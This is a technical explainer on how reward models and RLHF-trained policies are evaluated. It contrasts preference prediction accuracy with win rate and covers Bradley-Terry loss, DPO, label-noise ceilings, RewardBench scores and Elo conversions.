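# Win rate and preference prediction accuracy as measures of reward models and the language models trained on them

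## Reward models, policies and what each metric scores

Preference training adjusts a language model so that it writes the answers people prefer. It usually involves two models. The policy is the language model that writes the answers. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers fit the reward model to human comparisons and then train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

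Preference prediction accuracy, a common measure of reward models, is the share of held-out answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Win rate, which is commonly used to evaluate policies, is the probability that a judge, either a person or another model, prefers the policy's answer to an opponent's answer on the same prompt. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages based on pairwise comparisons.

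### From comparisons to a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He met the woman at a festival a few days ago, and they will cycle to the beach. In one candidate summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. The other includes the cycling, the fact that this is his first date, and his nerves. If a labeler reads the post and prefers the second summary, the result is one preference pair, in which the post is the prompt $x$, the second summary is the preferred answer $y_w$ and the first is the rejected answer $y_l$.

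Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. To speed up the collection of comparisons, labelers ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

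To turn such choices into a numerical score, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If the cycling summary has a reward of 1.5 and the other summary 0.5, the predicted chance that a labeler picks the cycling summary is about 73%.

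The reward model is normally a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number. Training minimizes the average negative log-probability of the choices people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

With the rewards above, the beach-date pair adds about 0.31 to the loss. If the two summaries' rewards were swapped, it would add about 1.31. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the preferred answer's reward up relative to the rejected one's, and the push is strongest when the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher.

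Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the result of either formula. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their reward model so that answers written by labelers scored zero on average. Only differences between rewards predict preferences, so the absolute reward "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is also stronger than it looks. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath's *Preference learning made easy* (2025), people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The assumption then implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but a real population's preferences may differ. Some newer reward models drop the single learned score. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning as part of the verdict.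 The Bradley-Terry form still "dominates current practice", according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*.

### From a reward model to a better policy

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. For the beach post, this might mean generating 16 summaries and discarding 15. The drawback is the extra compute needed to generate $n$ answers for every query.

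Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training begins from a starting policy, typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. Without some restraint the policy can drift into text unlike anything the reward model saw in its own training, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy:

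$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In this objective $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The second expression is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy puts more probability on answers that were unlikely under the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues also use the penalty to keep the policy from producing only one kind of answer.

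Best-of-n sampling also changes the distribution of answers, even though it changes no weights, and its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is about 1.8 for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of the same method but poor for comparing different methods.

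Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that under the KL-penalized objective, each reward function has one optimal policy, and each policy implies a reward function. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, this implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and under the starting policy. DPO fits the implicit reward to the preference pairs with the same logistic loss, which trains the policy directly. A separate reward model can still supervise the DPO run, as in *RightDiff* (2026), which tests a generative reward model partly by the win rates of the resulting policy.

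### Scoring a classifier and scoring a generator

Accuracy measures how often the reward model, used as a classifier, ranks a pair of existing answers in the same order as the people who labeled them. Win rate measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to an opponent's. The policy generates a new answer for each comparison, which may be one that no labeler has seen.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers held out of training 69.6% of the time. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT policy to those of GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples, the figure was 71%. The win rate fell by 14 points because the baseline was stronger, although the reward model and the policy were the same in both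 comparisons.

Zhang and Ranganath formalize the distinction with two conditions for any evaluation of a generator that uses only preference data. First, in the simplest case, with one prompt and one answer from each side, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the generator's answer. Second, it must weight prompts and answers by how often they occur, so that an answer the generator almost never writes has almost no effect on the score. They prove that only win rate satisfies both conditions, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. Accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second condition because the generator may hardly ever produce the pairs in the dataset.

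The theorem is about judging generators, and it rules out using accuracy on old pairs to measure the quality of a policy's new answers. It does not make accuracy a bad measure of a reward model as a classifier, and it does not specify which prompts or which opponent to use.

### How much of a win rate belongs to the reward model

A reward model doesn't generate text, so it has no win rate of its own. Developers can only measure the win rate of a policy trained or steered with it. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the "ultimate test" of a reward model, but explain that developers seldom run it because each candidate needs its own training run. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for a single policy of 6.7 billion parameters, small by later standards. Accuracy needs only one pass over a stored dataset,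 which largely explains why it became the default.

A policy's win rate is also an indirect test of the reward model, because other parts of the pipeline affect it. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies from the same starting model on the Reddit summarization task and measured their win rates against human-written summaries. DPO reached about 61% and PPO 57% at a sampling temperature of zero (temperature controls how random the output is). At high temperatures, the PPO policy's win rate could fall to that of the untuned base model. An evaluator who saw only that result might well have blamed the reward model, although only the temperature had changed.

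A reward model's usefulness also depends on the starting policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that performance after reinforcement learning can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy are built from different base models, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved in a simplified setting, and observed in experiments, that which reward model works best can depend on the starting policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds that this usefulness also depends on the learning algorithm.

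A fair comparison of reward models therefore holds everything else fixed. *EnGRICH* (2026) does this with four training runs that share the same prompts, starting policy, optimization settings and generation budget. Each run lasts 100 steps, so only the frozen reward model differs. Any gap in win rate beyond chance can then be attributed to the reward model, but only for that starting policy and optimizer. Best-of-n sampling is another control, and it takes less compute. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it separates the quality of the reward model from the behaviour of PPO.

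Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem "objective mismatch". Developers train the reward model to classify pairs, train the policy to maximize the reward model's output, and then evaluate the policy by a third standard. Nothing in the mathematics forces these three objectives to agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) draws the milder conclusion that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model, and that evaluators should ideally look at both the policy and the reward model.

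### Gold and proxy reward

Studying the gap between the two metrics takes many judgments, and human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the human. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The policy is trained to maximize the score of one of these smaller models, which is called the proxy reward. In ordinary practice, human preference takes the place of the gold reward, and every reward model is a proxy.

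Using a gold reward model instead of human judges makes both metrics cheaper to measure. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a gold reward model judges win rates. Every 50 training steps, it also ranks pairs of the policy's own answers, and the experimenters check the proxy's accuracy against those rankings. However, a gold model's labels can be unrealistically consistent. Gao and colleagues' gold model always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas the researchers in the summarization project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Experiments of this type show how a proxy diverges from a known target, but not how closely that target matches human preferences.

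### Two traps in the vocabulary

The word "reference" has two meanings in this literature. In Rafailov and colleagues' equations, the reference policy is the starting policy, which appears in the KL penalty. In their experiments, the reference summaries are human-written texts used as the opponent in a win rate. It is safer to call the policy the "starting policy" and keep "reference" for the opponent.

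The term "win rate" sometimes refers to preference prediction accuracy. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports "win-rates" of 52% to 53% for three reward models, but defines the term as the percentage of test pairs in which the model correctly identifies the preferred answer. These figures mean that the reward models predicted preferences slightly better than chance, not that three policies narrowly beat an opponent.

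### Three choices that depend on the metrics

Developers must choose between the metrics whenever they have several candidate models and can keep only one. They first face this choice when selecting a reward model. They can measure every candidate's accuracy immediately, but to measure win rate they must train a policy with each candidate, or at least use it for best-of-n sampling.

Another decision comes during reinforcement learning, when the developer must pick one checkpoint, a saved state of the policy, from a run that may have produced dozens. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can't guide this choice if the reward model is frozen, because it is the same at every checkpoint. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a common compromise, in which the developers compared candidate policies by reward model score to save money and had human evaluators judge only the major versions. They also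 computed win rates against ChatGPT with GPT-4 as the judge, because their own reward model might favour a policy trained to maximise its scores.

The last choice is which checkpoint of a DPO run to keep. A DPO policy has an implicit reward function, so each checkpoint can both classify preference pairs and generate responses. Its accuracy and win rate can peak at different checkpoints.

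## Preference prediction accuracy

On a test set $D$ of $N$ held-out pairs, where $y_{w,i}$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x_i$ and $y_{l,i}$ the rejected one, the accuracy of a reward model $r$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r, D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > r(x_i,y_{l,i})\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so random scores give an accuracy of about 50%. The same formula works for the implicit reward of a DPO policy. A language model acting as a judge can pick the better answer directly, and its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the labeler's choice.

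Measured accuracy depends on how developers split their data into training and test sets. Ouyang and colleagues split theirs by user, so that no customer's prompts appear in both sets. If a random split had put some pairs from a ranking in the training set and the rest in the test set, the accuracy figure would partly have measured how well the reward model remembered the answers. The model did overfit after a single pass when they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, because up to 36 pairs shared the same nine answers. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together fixed this.

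### Ties, and one correct answer in four

Labelers sometimes have no preference. Frick and colleagues drop those cases when they compute accuracy, and Stiennon and colleagues drop them when they compute how often people agree. Dropping them removes many of the closest comparisons, which probably raises the resulting figure. Accuracy computed this way also can't show whether a reward model recognizes when two answers are equally good.

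Ties can come from the model too. A reward model with a continuous output rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but a judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 often does. The strict inequality above counts every tie as an error. Counting each tie as half correct instead gives the same accuracy, on average, as breaking ties at random.

RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, uses four answers per prompt in most of its categories. One answer, $y^*$, is correct, and the reward model earns the point only if it scores that answer above all three wrong ones:

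$$\mathrm{Acc}_4(r, D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,r(x_i,y^*_i) > \max_{j\in\{1,2,3\}} r(x_i,y_{i,j})\Big]$$

Random scores now succeed 25% of the time. If a judge gives its top rating to two answers and one of them is correct, it earns half a point. A three-way tie earns a third and a four-way tie a quarter.

The lower baseline leaves more room between weak and strong models, but it makes the percentages hard to compare with those from pairs. Suppose a reward model beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time. If its comparisons with three wrong answers were independent, it would win all of them 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). The same correct answer takes part in each comparison, so they are not independent, and the true figure lies between 73% and 90%. Part of any drop in accuracy from a two-answer benchmark to a four-answer one therefore comes from having more wrong answers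 to beat.

### Order without size

Accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore leaves accuracy the same, but it changes the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula derives from those rewards, which changes log loss and calibration.

Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ widely in log loss, the quantity that reward model training minimizes. Suppose two models each rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly. The first always separates the two answers by 1.39 points, which corresponds to 80% confidence in its choice, and the second always separates them by 5 points, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence. The first model's log loss is 0.50 and the second's is 1.01. By this measure, the second model is worse than one that always gives both answers equal scores, which would have a log loss of 0.69.

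A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the pairs on which it is 80% confident, people should prefer its choice 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into bins by their probability and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{freq}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average predicted probability, and $\mathrm{freq}_b$ is how often the predicted outcome occurred. The first model above has an error of zero and the second 0.19. Good calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a model that assigns 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers.

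Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined how closely calibration and accuracy go together in practice. They took the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and converted each set of four scores into four probabilities of being the best answer. For this they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options by dividing each answer's exponentiated reward by the sum over all four. (The formula in their appendix divides the raw scores. Raw rewards can be negative, so this is presumably shorthand.)

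Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score, but a model can still do well on one measure and less well on the other. Among the benchmark's categories, it was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety and staying on topic allow degrees of quality, whereas one slip can make a mathematical answer wrong, which makes confidence a poorer guide.

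RewardBench 2 labels answers as right or wrong, but not by what share of people prefer each one. A reward model that had correctly learned that 73% of people prefer some answer would look underconfident if the benchmark always counted that answer as correct. Thies and colleagues also prove that calibration on pairs and calibration on the top choice among several don't imply each other. Their RewardBench 2 result therefore doesn't establish that the same models are calibrated to human disagreement over pairs, which is what the Bradley-Terry formula is meant to describe.

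### The ceiling that label noise sets

A perfect reward model would still fall short of 100% on human labels, because people disagree. For a given pair, let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers the first answer. The reward model gives the same verdict every time. If it favours the first answer, it matches a random label with probability $p$, and if it favours the second, with probability $1-p$. The best it can do is side with the majority. Averaged over all pairs, the highest possible accuracy is

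$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big]$$

Two independent labelers agree if both choose the first answer or both choose the second, so their agreement rate is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]$$

Suppose labelers prefer one answer 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 60% of the time in the other half. A perfect model always picks the answer most labelers prefer, so it agrees with a single label on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 75% overall. Two labelers agree with each other on 82% of the first group and 52% of the second, or 67% overall. Their agreement is lower because an individual labeler is sometimes in the minority.

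A reward model that scored 70% on these pairs would predict a labeler's choice better than another labeler could, but it would still be five points below the maximum. Headlines about "superhuman" agreement can therefore be true even when the result is unimpressive. The majority choice of three labelers would also predict better than a single labeler, matching a fourth labeler's choice about 70% of the time in this example.

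Evaluators rarely know $p$ for each pair, but they often know the agreement rate $A$, which is enough to bracket the ceiling:

$$A \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc}_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The lower bound holds because $p^2+(1-p)^2$ is never greater than $\max(p,1-p)$. The ceiling equals $A$ when labelers are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. The upper bound comes from solving $A = m^2+(1-m)^2$ for the majority share $m$ on a single pair. Because $m$ is a concave function of $A$, variation in agreement between pairs can only lower the average majority share. The ceiling reaches the upper bound when every pair has the same majority share. An agreement rate of 67% puts the ceiling between 67% and 79%, a range that includes the true value of 75%.

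These formulas assume that labels are independent draws from one population and that the model doesn't know who is labeling. They also treat $p$ as fixed, although it depends on how people label. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Some of the disagreement in ordinary labels therefore probably comes from haste or oversight, and more careful labeling would raise the ceiling on accuracy.

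### Reading published figures

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared several ways of predicting a labeler's choice between two summaries of a Reddit post. On summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter starting policy, another labeler matched the choice 70.8% of the time, and a reward model of the same size matched it 69.7% of the time. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.1 points, so the two rates are indistinguishable. An agreement rate of 70.8% puts the ceiling on accuracy between 71% and 82%, so the reward model may have had as much as 12 points left to gain.

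Their results for pairs from a smaller starting policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, fit the theory well. Two labelers agreed on 68.6% of the pairs, the larger reward model agreed with a labeler on 70.8%, and the combined vote of at least three labelers did so on 74.4%. Closing the remaining gap through scale alone would have been slow, because doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

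Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward models had learned widely shared preferences or the tastes of particular labelers. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group with three random seeds. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The gap suggests that a small part of what the models had learned was specific to the labelers who supplied the training data.

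The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 73% and 84%. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of labelers who supplied no training data and who agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Comparing the 69.6% with that figure would mix two populations, because the 69.6% comes from rotating groups of the original labelers.

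Accuracy is similar on raw votes from the public. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages. The table shows accuracy on these votes in 2024, excluding ties.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Arena votes |
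|---|---|
| Several model judges combined | 68.6% |
| Best single model judge (GPT-4o) | 67.7% |
| Best reward model (Athene-RM-70B) | 66.6% |
| Baseline that favours the longer answer | 59.8% |

The leading scores look low, but they may be close to the highest accuracy possible on this dataset. That maximum is unknown because each Arena user votes on an answer to their own prompt, so there is no second label from which to calculate an agreement rate. The top scores are close together, which could mean that the best models are near the maximum or that they make the same mistakes.

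The length baseline is a more useful comparison here than the 50% chance level, because a reward model at 60% does hardly better than a rule that considers only length. The wording of the instructions also affects the accuracy of model judges. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% with one standard judging prompt and 62.8% with another, a larger gap than the one between the best judge and the best reward model.

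### The same reward model on different pairs

A reward model's accuracy depends on which pairs it is tested on. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by testing the same predictors on two sets of summaries, one from the 6.7-billion-parameter starting policy and the other from the policy optimized with reinforcement learning. Within each set, both summaries in a pair came from the same policy at the same temperature, so no predictor could gain accuracy by recognizing the better policy's output. ROUGE, an older automatic metric, measures a summary's word overlap with one written by a person. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

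| Predictor of a labeler's choice | Starting policy's summaries | Optimized policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% (2.6) | 60.4% (5.9) |
| 6.7-billion reward model | 69.7% (1.1) | 62.3% (2.1) |
| 1.3-billion reward model | 67.5% (1.1) | 57.4% (2.0) |
| Longer summary | 56.9% (0.6) | 55.8% (2.2) |
| ROUGE | 56.9% (0.6) | 49.9% (2.1) |

The larger reward model's accuracy fell by about seven points on the optimized policy's summaries. Agreement between labelers also fell, by about ten points, and the ceiling on accuracy for these summaries lies between 60% and 73%. The estimate of labeler agreement is too noisy to show which fell further. Still, much of the model's drop seems to have come from harder pairs rather than from the model becoming unreliable. The summaries in a pair may have been closer in quality after optimization, which would make them harder for both the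 model and people to choose between.

Accuracy varied much more on other test sets. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it misreported who did what, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time. On news articles, which it had not been trained on, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time. The model was also biased towards longer summaries, which its average accuracy on ordinary pairs would not have shown. When people improved a summary with small edits that made it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version less than two-thirds of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it about 76% of the time.

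Targeted pairs can reverse the ranking of two reward models. The larger model was more accurate in both columns of the table. Yet given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the smaller model preferred the single title 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%. However, the smaller model usually made the mistake of preferring summaries with an irrelevant "What should I do?" at the end, and the larger one usually didn't.

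Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. A test set with answers from only one language model could therefore favour some reward models over others, so RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models and some written by people.

### How curated benchmarks raise the ceiling

The first RewardBench, from 2024, contains 2,985 prompts with two answers each, in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. According to Frick and colleagues, many pairs come from existing chat benchmarks and have hand-checked labels. Others pair working code with buggy code, or a proper refusal with an improper one. Some are adversarial examples, designed to mislead a judge.

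RewardBench 2, from June 2025, has 1,865 prompts in six categories. About 70% are questions that real users asked chatbots and that earlier benchmarks had not used. The curators checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations, since a reward model might otherwise score well because the prompts were familiar.

| Category | Prompts | Fault in the wrong answers | Main check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
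| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tests the rule |
| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Complies with a request it should decline | A language model applies a rubric; people check half |
| Focus | 495 | Off topic or unresponsive | People check the method of generation |
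| Ties | 102 | Incorrect, where several correct answers exist | Manual check |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores, so each of the 160 instruction-following prompts counts about three times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts.

The ties category differs from the others because its result, unlike ordinary accuracy, depends on the size of the reward model's scores as well as their order. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. Part of the result depends on whether the model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If a model scores "red" at 3, "green" at 1 and "brown" at 0, the order is right, but the gap of 1 between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the gap of 2 between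 the two correct answers.

Curation raises accuracy mainly by raising the ceiling. If one answer contains a bug and the other doesn't, nearly every competent labeler will make the same choice, so $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Curators also discard doubtful cases. For the factuality category, Malik and colleagues removed about 30% of the examples because the two language models chose different answers as the most accurate. Similarly, when selecting reward models, Stiennon and colleagues kept only validation labels given with enough confidence that they expected 80% of them, on average, to match a researcher's choice.

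Artificial errors can also make the task easier. Many of the wrong answers in the factuality category come from models that the curators told to make subtle mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble when all the wrong answers contained natural mistakes. Frick and colleagues object that artificial errors don't resemble the answers a reward model must score during training.

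Frick and colleagues instead sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model, checked them automatically, for example by running tests on code, and formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% accuracy across five subjects, about two points above its accuracy on Arena votes. Because accuracy on verified answers can come close to 100%, almost all of the 31-point shortfall is due to the model's own errors. On Arena votes, an unknown part of the shortfall is due to disagreement among people.

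### Leading scores

The table below shows some of the highest scores on RewardBench 2 when Malik and colleagues published it. Chance is 25%.

| Model | Type | Overall | Precise instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | Judge | 77.2% | 55.3% | 90.9% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 76.7% | 37.2% | 95.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 76.5% | 41.9% | 96.4% |
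| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5% | 41.9% | 89.5% |

These figures are from June 2025. The best score on a fixed benchmark can't fall, so the leading score in 2026 is at least 77.2%, and judges based on current models probably exceed it because language models have improved a great deal since then. At the time, dedicated reward models and general-purpose judges scored about the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7%, well below the smaller Flash model, so a more capable language model was not always a better judge. Precise instruction following was the weakest category for every model in the table, but it has only 160 prompts, so differences of a few points in that category mean little.

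Reward models typically scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. RewardBench 2 uses harder material, but having four answers to choose from instead of two would have lowered the scores anyway.

A high position on a curated benchmark does not guarantee accuracy on human votes. Three reward models appear in both RewardBench 2 and the Arena test by Frick and colleagues:

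| Reward model | Arena votes (chance 50%) | RewardBench 2 (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 73.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 75.8% |

The last of the three models has the best curated score but the worst score on human votes, where it fell below the length baseline. Which score is more informative about a policy trained with the reward model is a separate empirical question.

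A reward model can be poor at choosing between two particular answers and still be good at telling which of two language models people prefer overall. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models whose answers appear in the Arena data, and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was 56.6% accurate on individual pairs, but its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human one. This was slightly higher than the 0.93 for Athene-RM-70B, which was ten points more accurate on individual pairs. Each language model appears in roughly 1,600 of the pairs, so errors unrelated to which model wrote the answer largely cancel out.

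## Win rate against a reference

A win rate is an average over prompts, answers and judgments. For a policy $\pi$, a reference $\rho$ and a judge $J$, it is

$$W_J(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P_J(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts, and $P_J(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer $y$ to the reference's answer $y'$. The verdict is uncertain because raters disagree with each other and because the same rater, human or model, can judge the same pair differently when asked again. If the reference is a set of human-written texts, $\rho$ puts all its probability on one answer per prompt.

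Each part of the formula can change the result. For example, a policy that beats its reference on 70% of chat prompts and 40% of coding prompts has a win rate of 64% if four-fifths of the prompts are chat and 46% if four-fifths are coding. A win rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the prompts, the sampling temperature, the reference and the judge.

AlpacaEval, for years a popular benchmark of this kind, fixes the instructions, the reference and the judge, and varies only the policy. It uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes. The benchmark averages the judge's probabilities of preferring the policy's response instead of counting its verdicts, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. Under this definition, any model scores 50% against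 itself, and swapping the policy and the reference turns a win rate of $W$ into $1-W$.

### Ties and Elo ratings

The usual convention counts a tie as half a win. If a policy has 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses, its win rate is 60% under that convention, 75% if the evaluator drops the ties, and 30% if only outright wins count.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for ties, but there are extensions that do. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes one by Rao and Kupper, in which a model of strength $s_1$ beats one of strength $s_2$ with probability

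$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{s_1}{s_1+\nu s_2}$$

The strengths are exponentiated rewards, and $\nu \ge 1$ sets how common ties are. At $\nu=1$ there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. At $\nu=1.5$, two equally strong models each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%.

The meaning of a tie is less clear. In the arena-style rating systems that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines, a tie lowers the higher-rated model's rating and raises the lower-rated model's. That makes sense if a tie is evidence that the models are equally good. But if the prompt was so easy that any decent model would answer it perfectly, a tie is almost no evidence of how the models compare.

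Leaderboards often report Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, instead of win rates. If two models have ratings $R_1$ and $R_2$, the first should win with probability

$$W=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_2-R_1)/400}}, \qquad R_1-R_2=400\,\log_{10}\frac{W}{1-W}$$

An Elo lead of 38 points corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, 100 points to 64%, and 200 points to 76%. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Small Elo leads can look more impressive than they are, because a model 38 points ahead still loses about 45 comparisons in 100.

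The conversion assumes that each model has a single strength that applies against every opponent. This assumption can fail even when the judge is perfectly consistent, because a language model's answers vary in quality.

### How the reference can decide the ranking

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for individual answers. Policy A's answers always have a reward of 1, while Policy B's have a reward of 4 or −1 with equal probability. The table shows each policy's win rate against two references, one whose answers always have a reward of 0 and one whose answers always have a reward of 3.

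| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a reference with reward 0 | 73% | 63% |
| Win rate against a reference with reward 3 | 12% | 37% |
| Average reward | 1.0 | 1.5 |

B's excellent answers beat the weak reference 98% of the time, only 25 percentage points more than A's decent answers. That gain does not make up for B's poor answers, which win just 27% of the time. A almost always loses to the strong reference, while B's excellent answers still beat it 73% of the time. The ranking of A and B flips when the reference's reward is about 0.8. In a direct comparison, B beats A 54% of the time.

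Converting these win rates to Elo shows how the single-strength assumption fails. A's win rates imply that the two references are 521 points apart, which is correct, but B's imply a gap of only 178 points.

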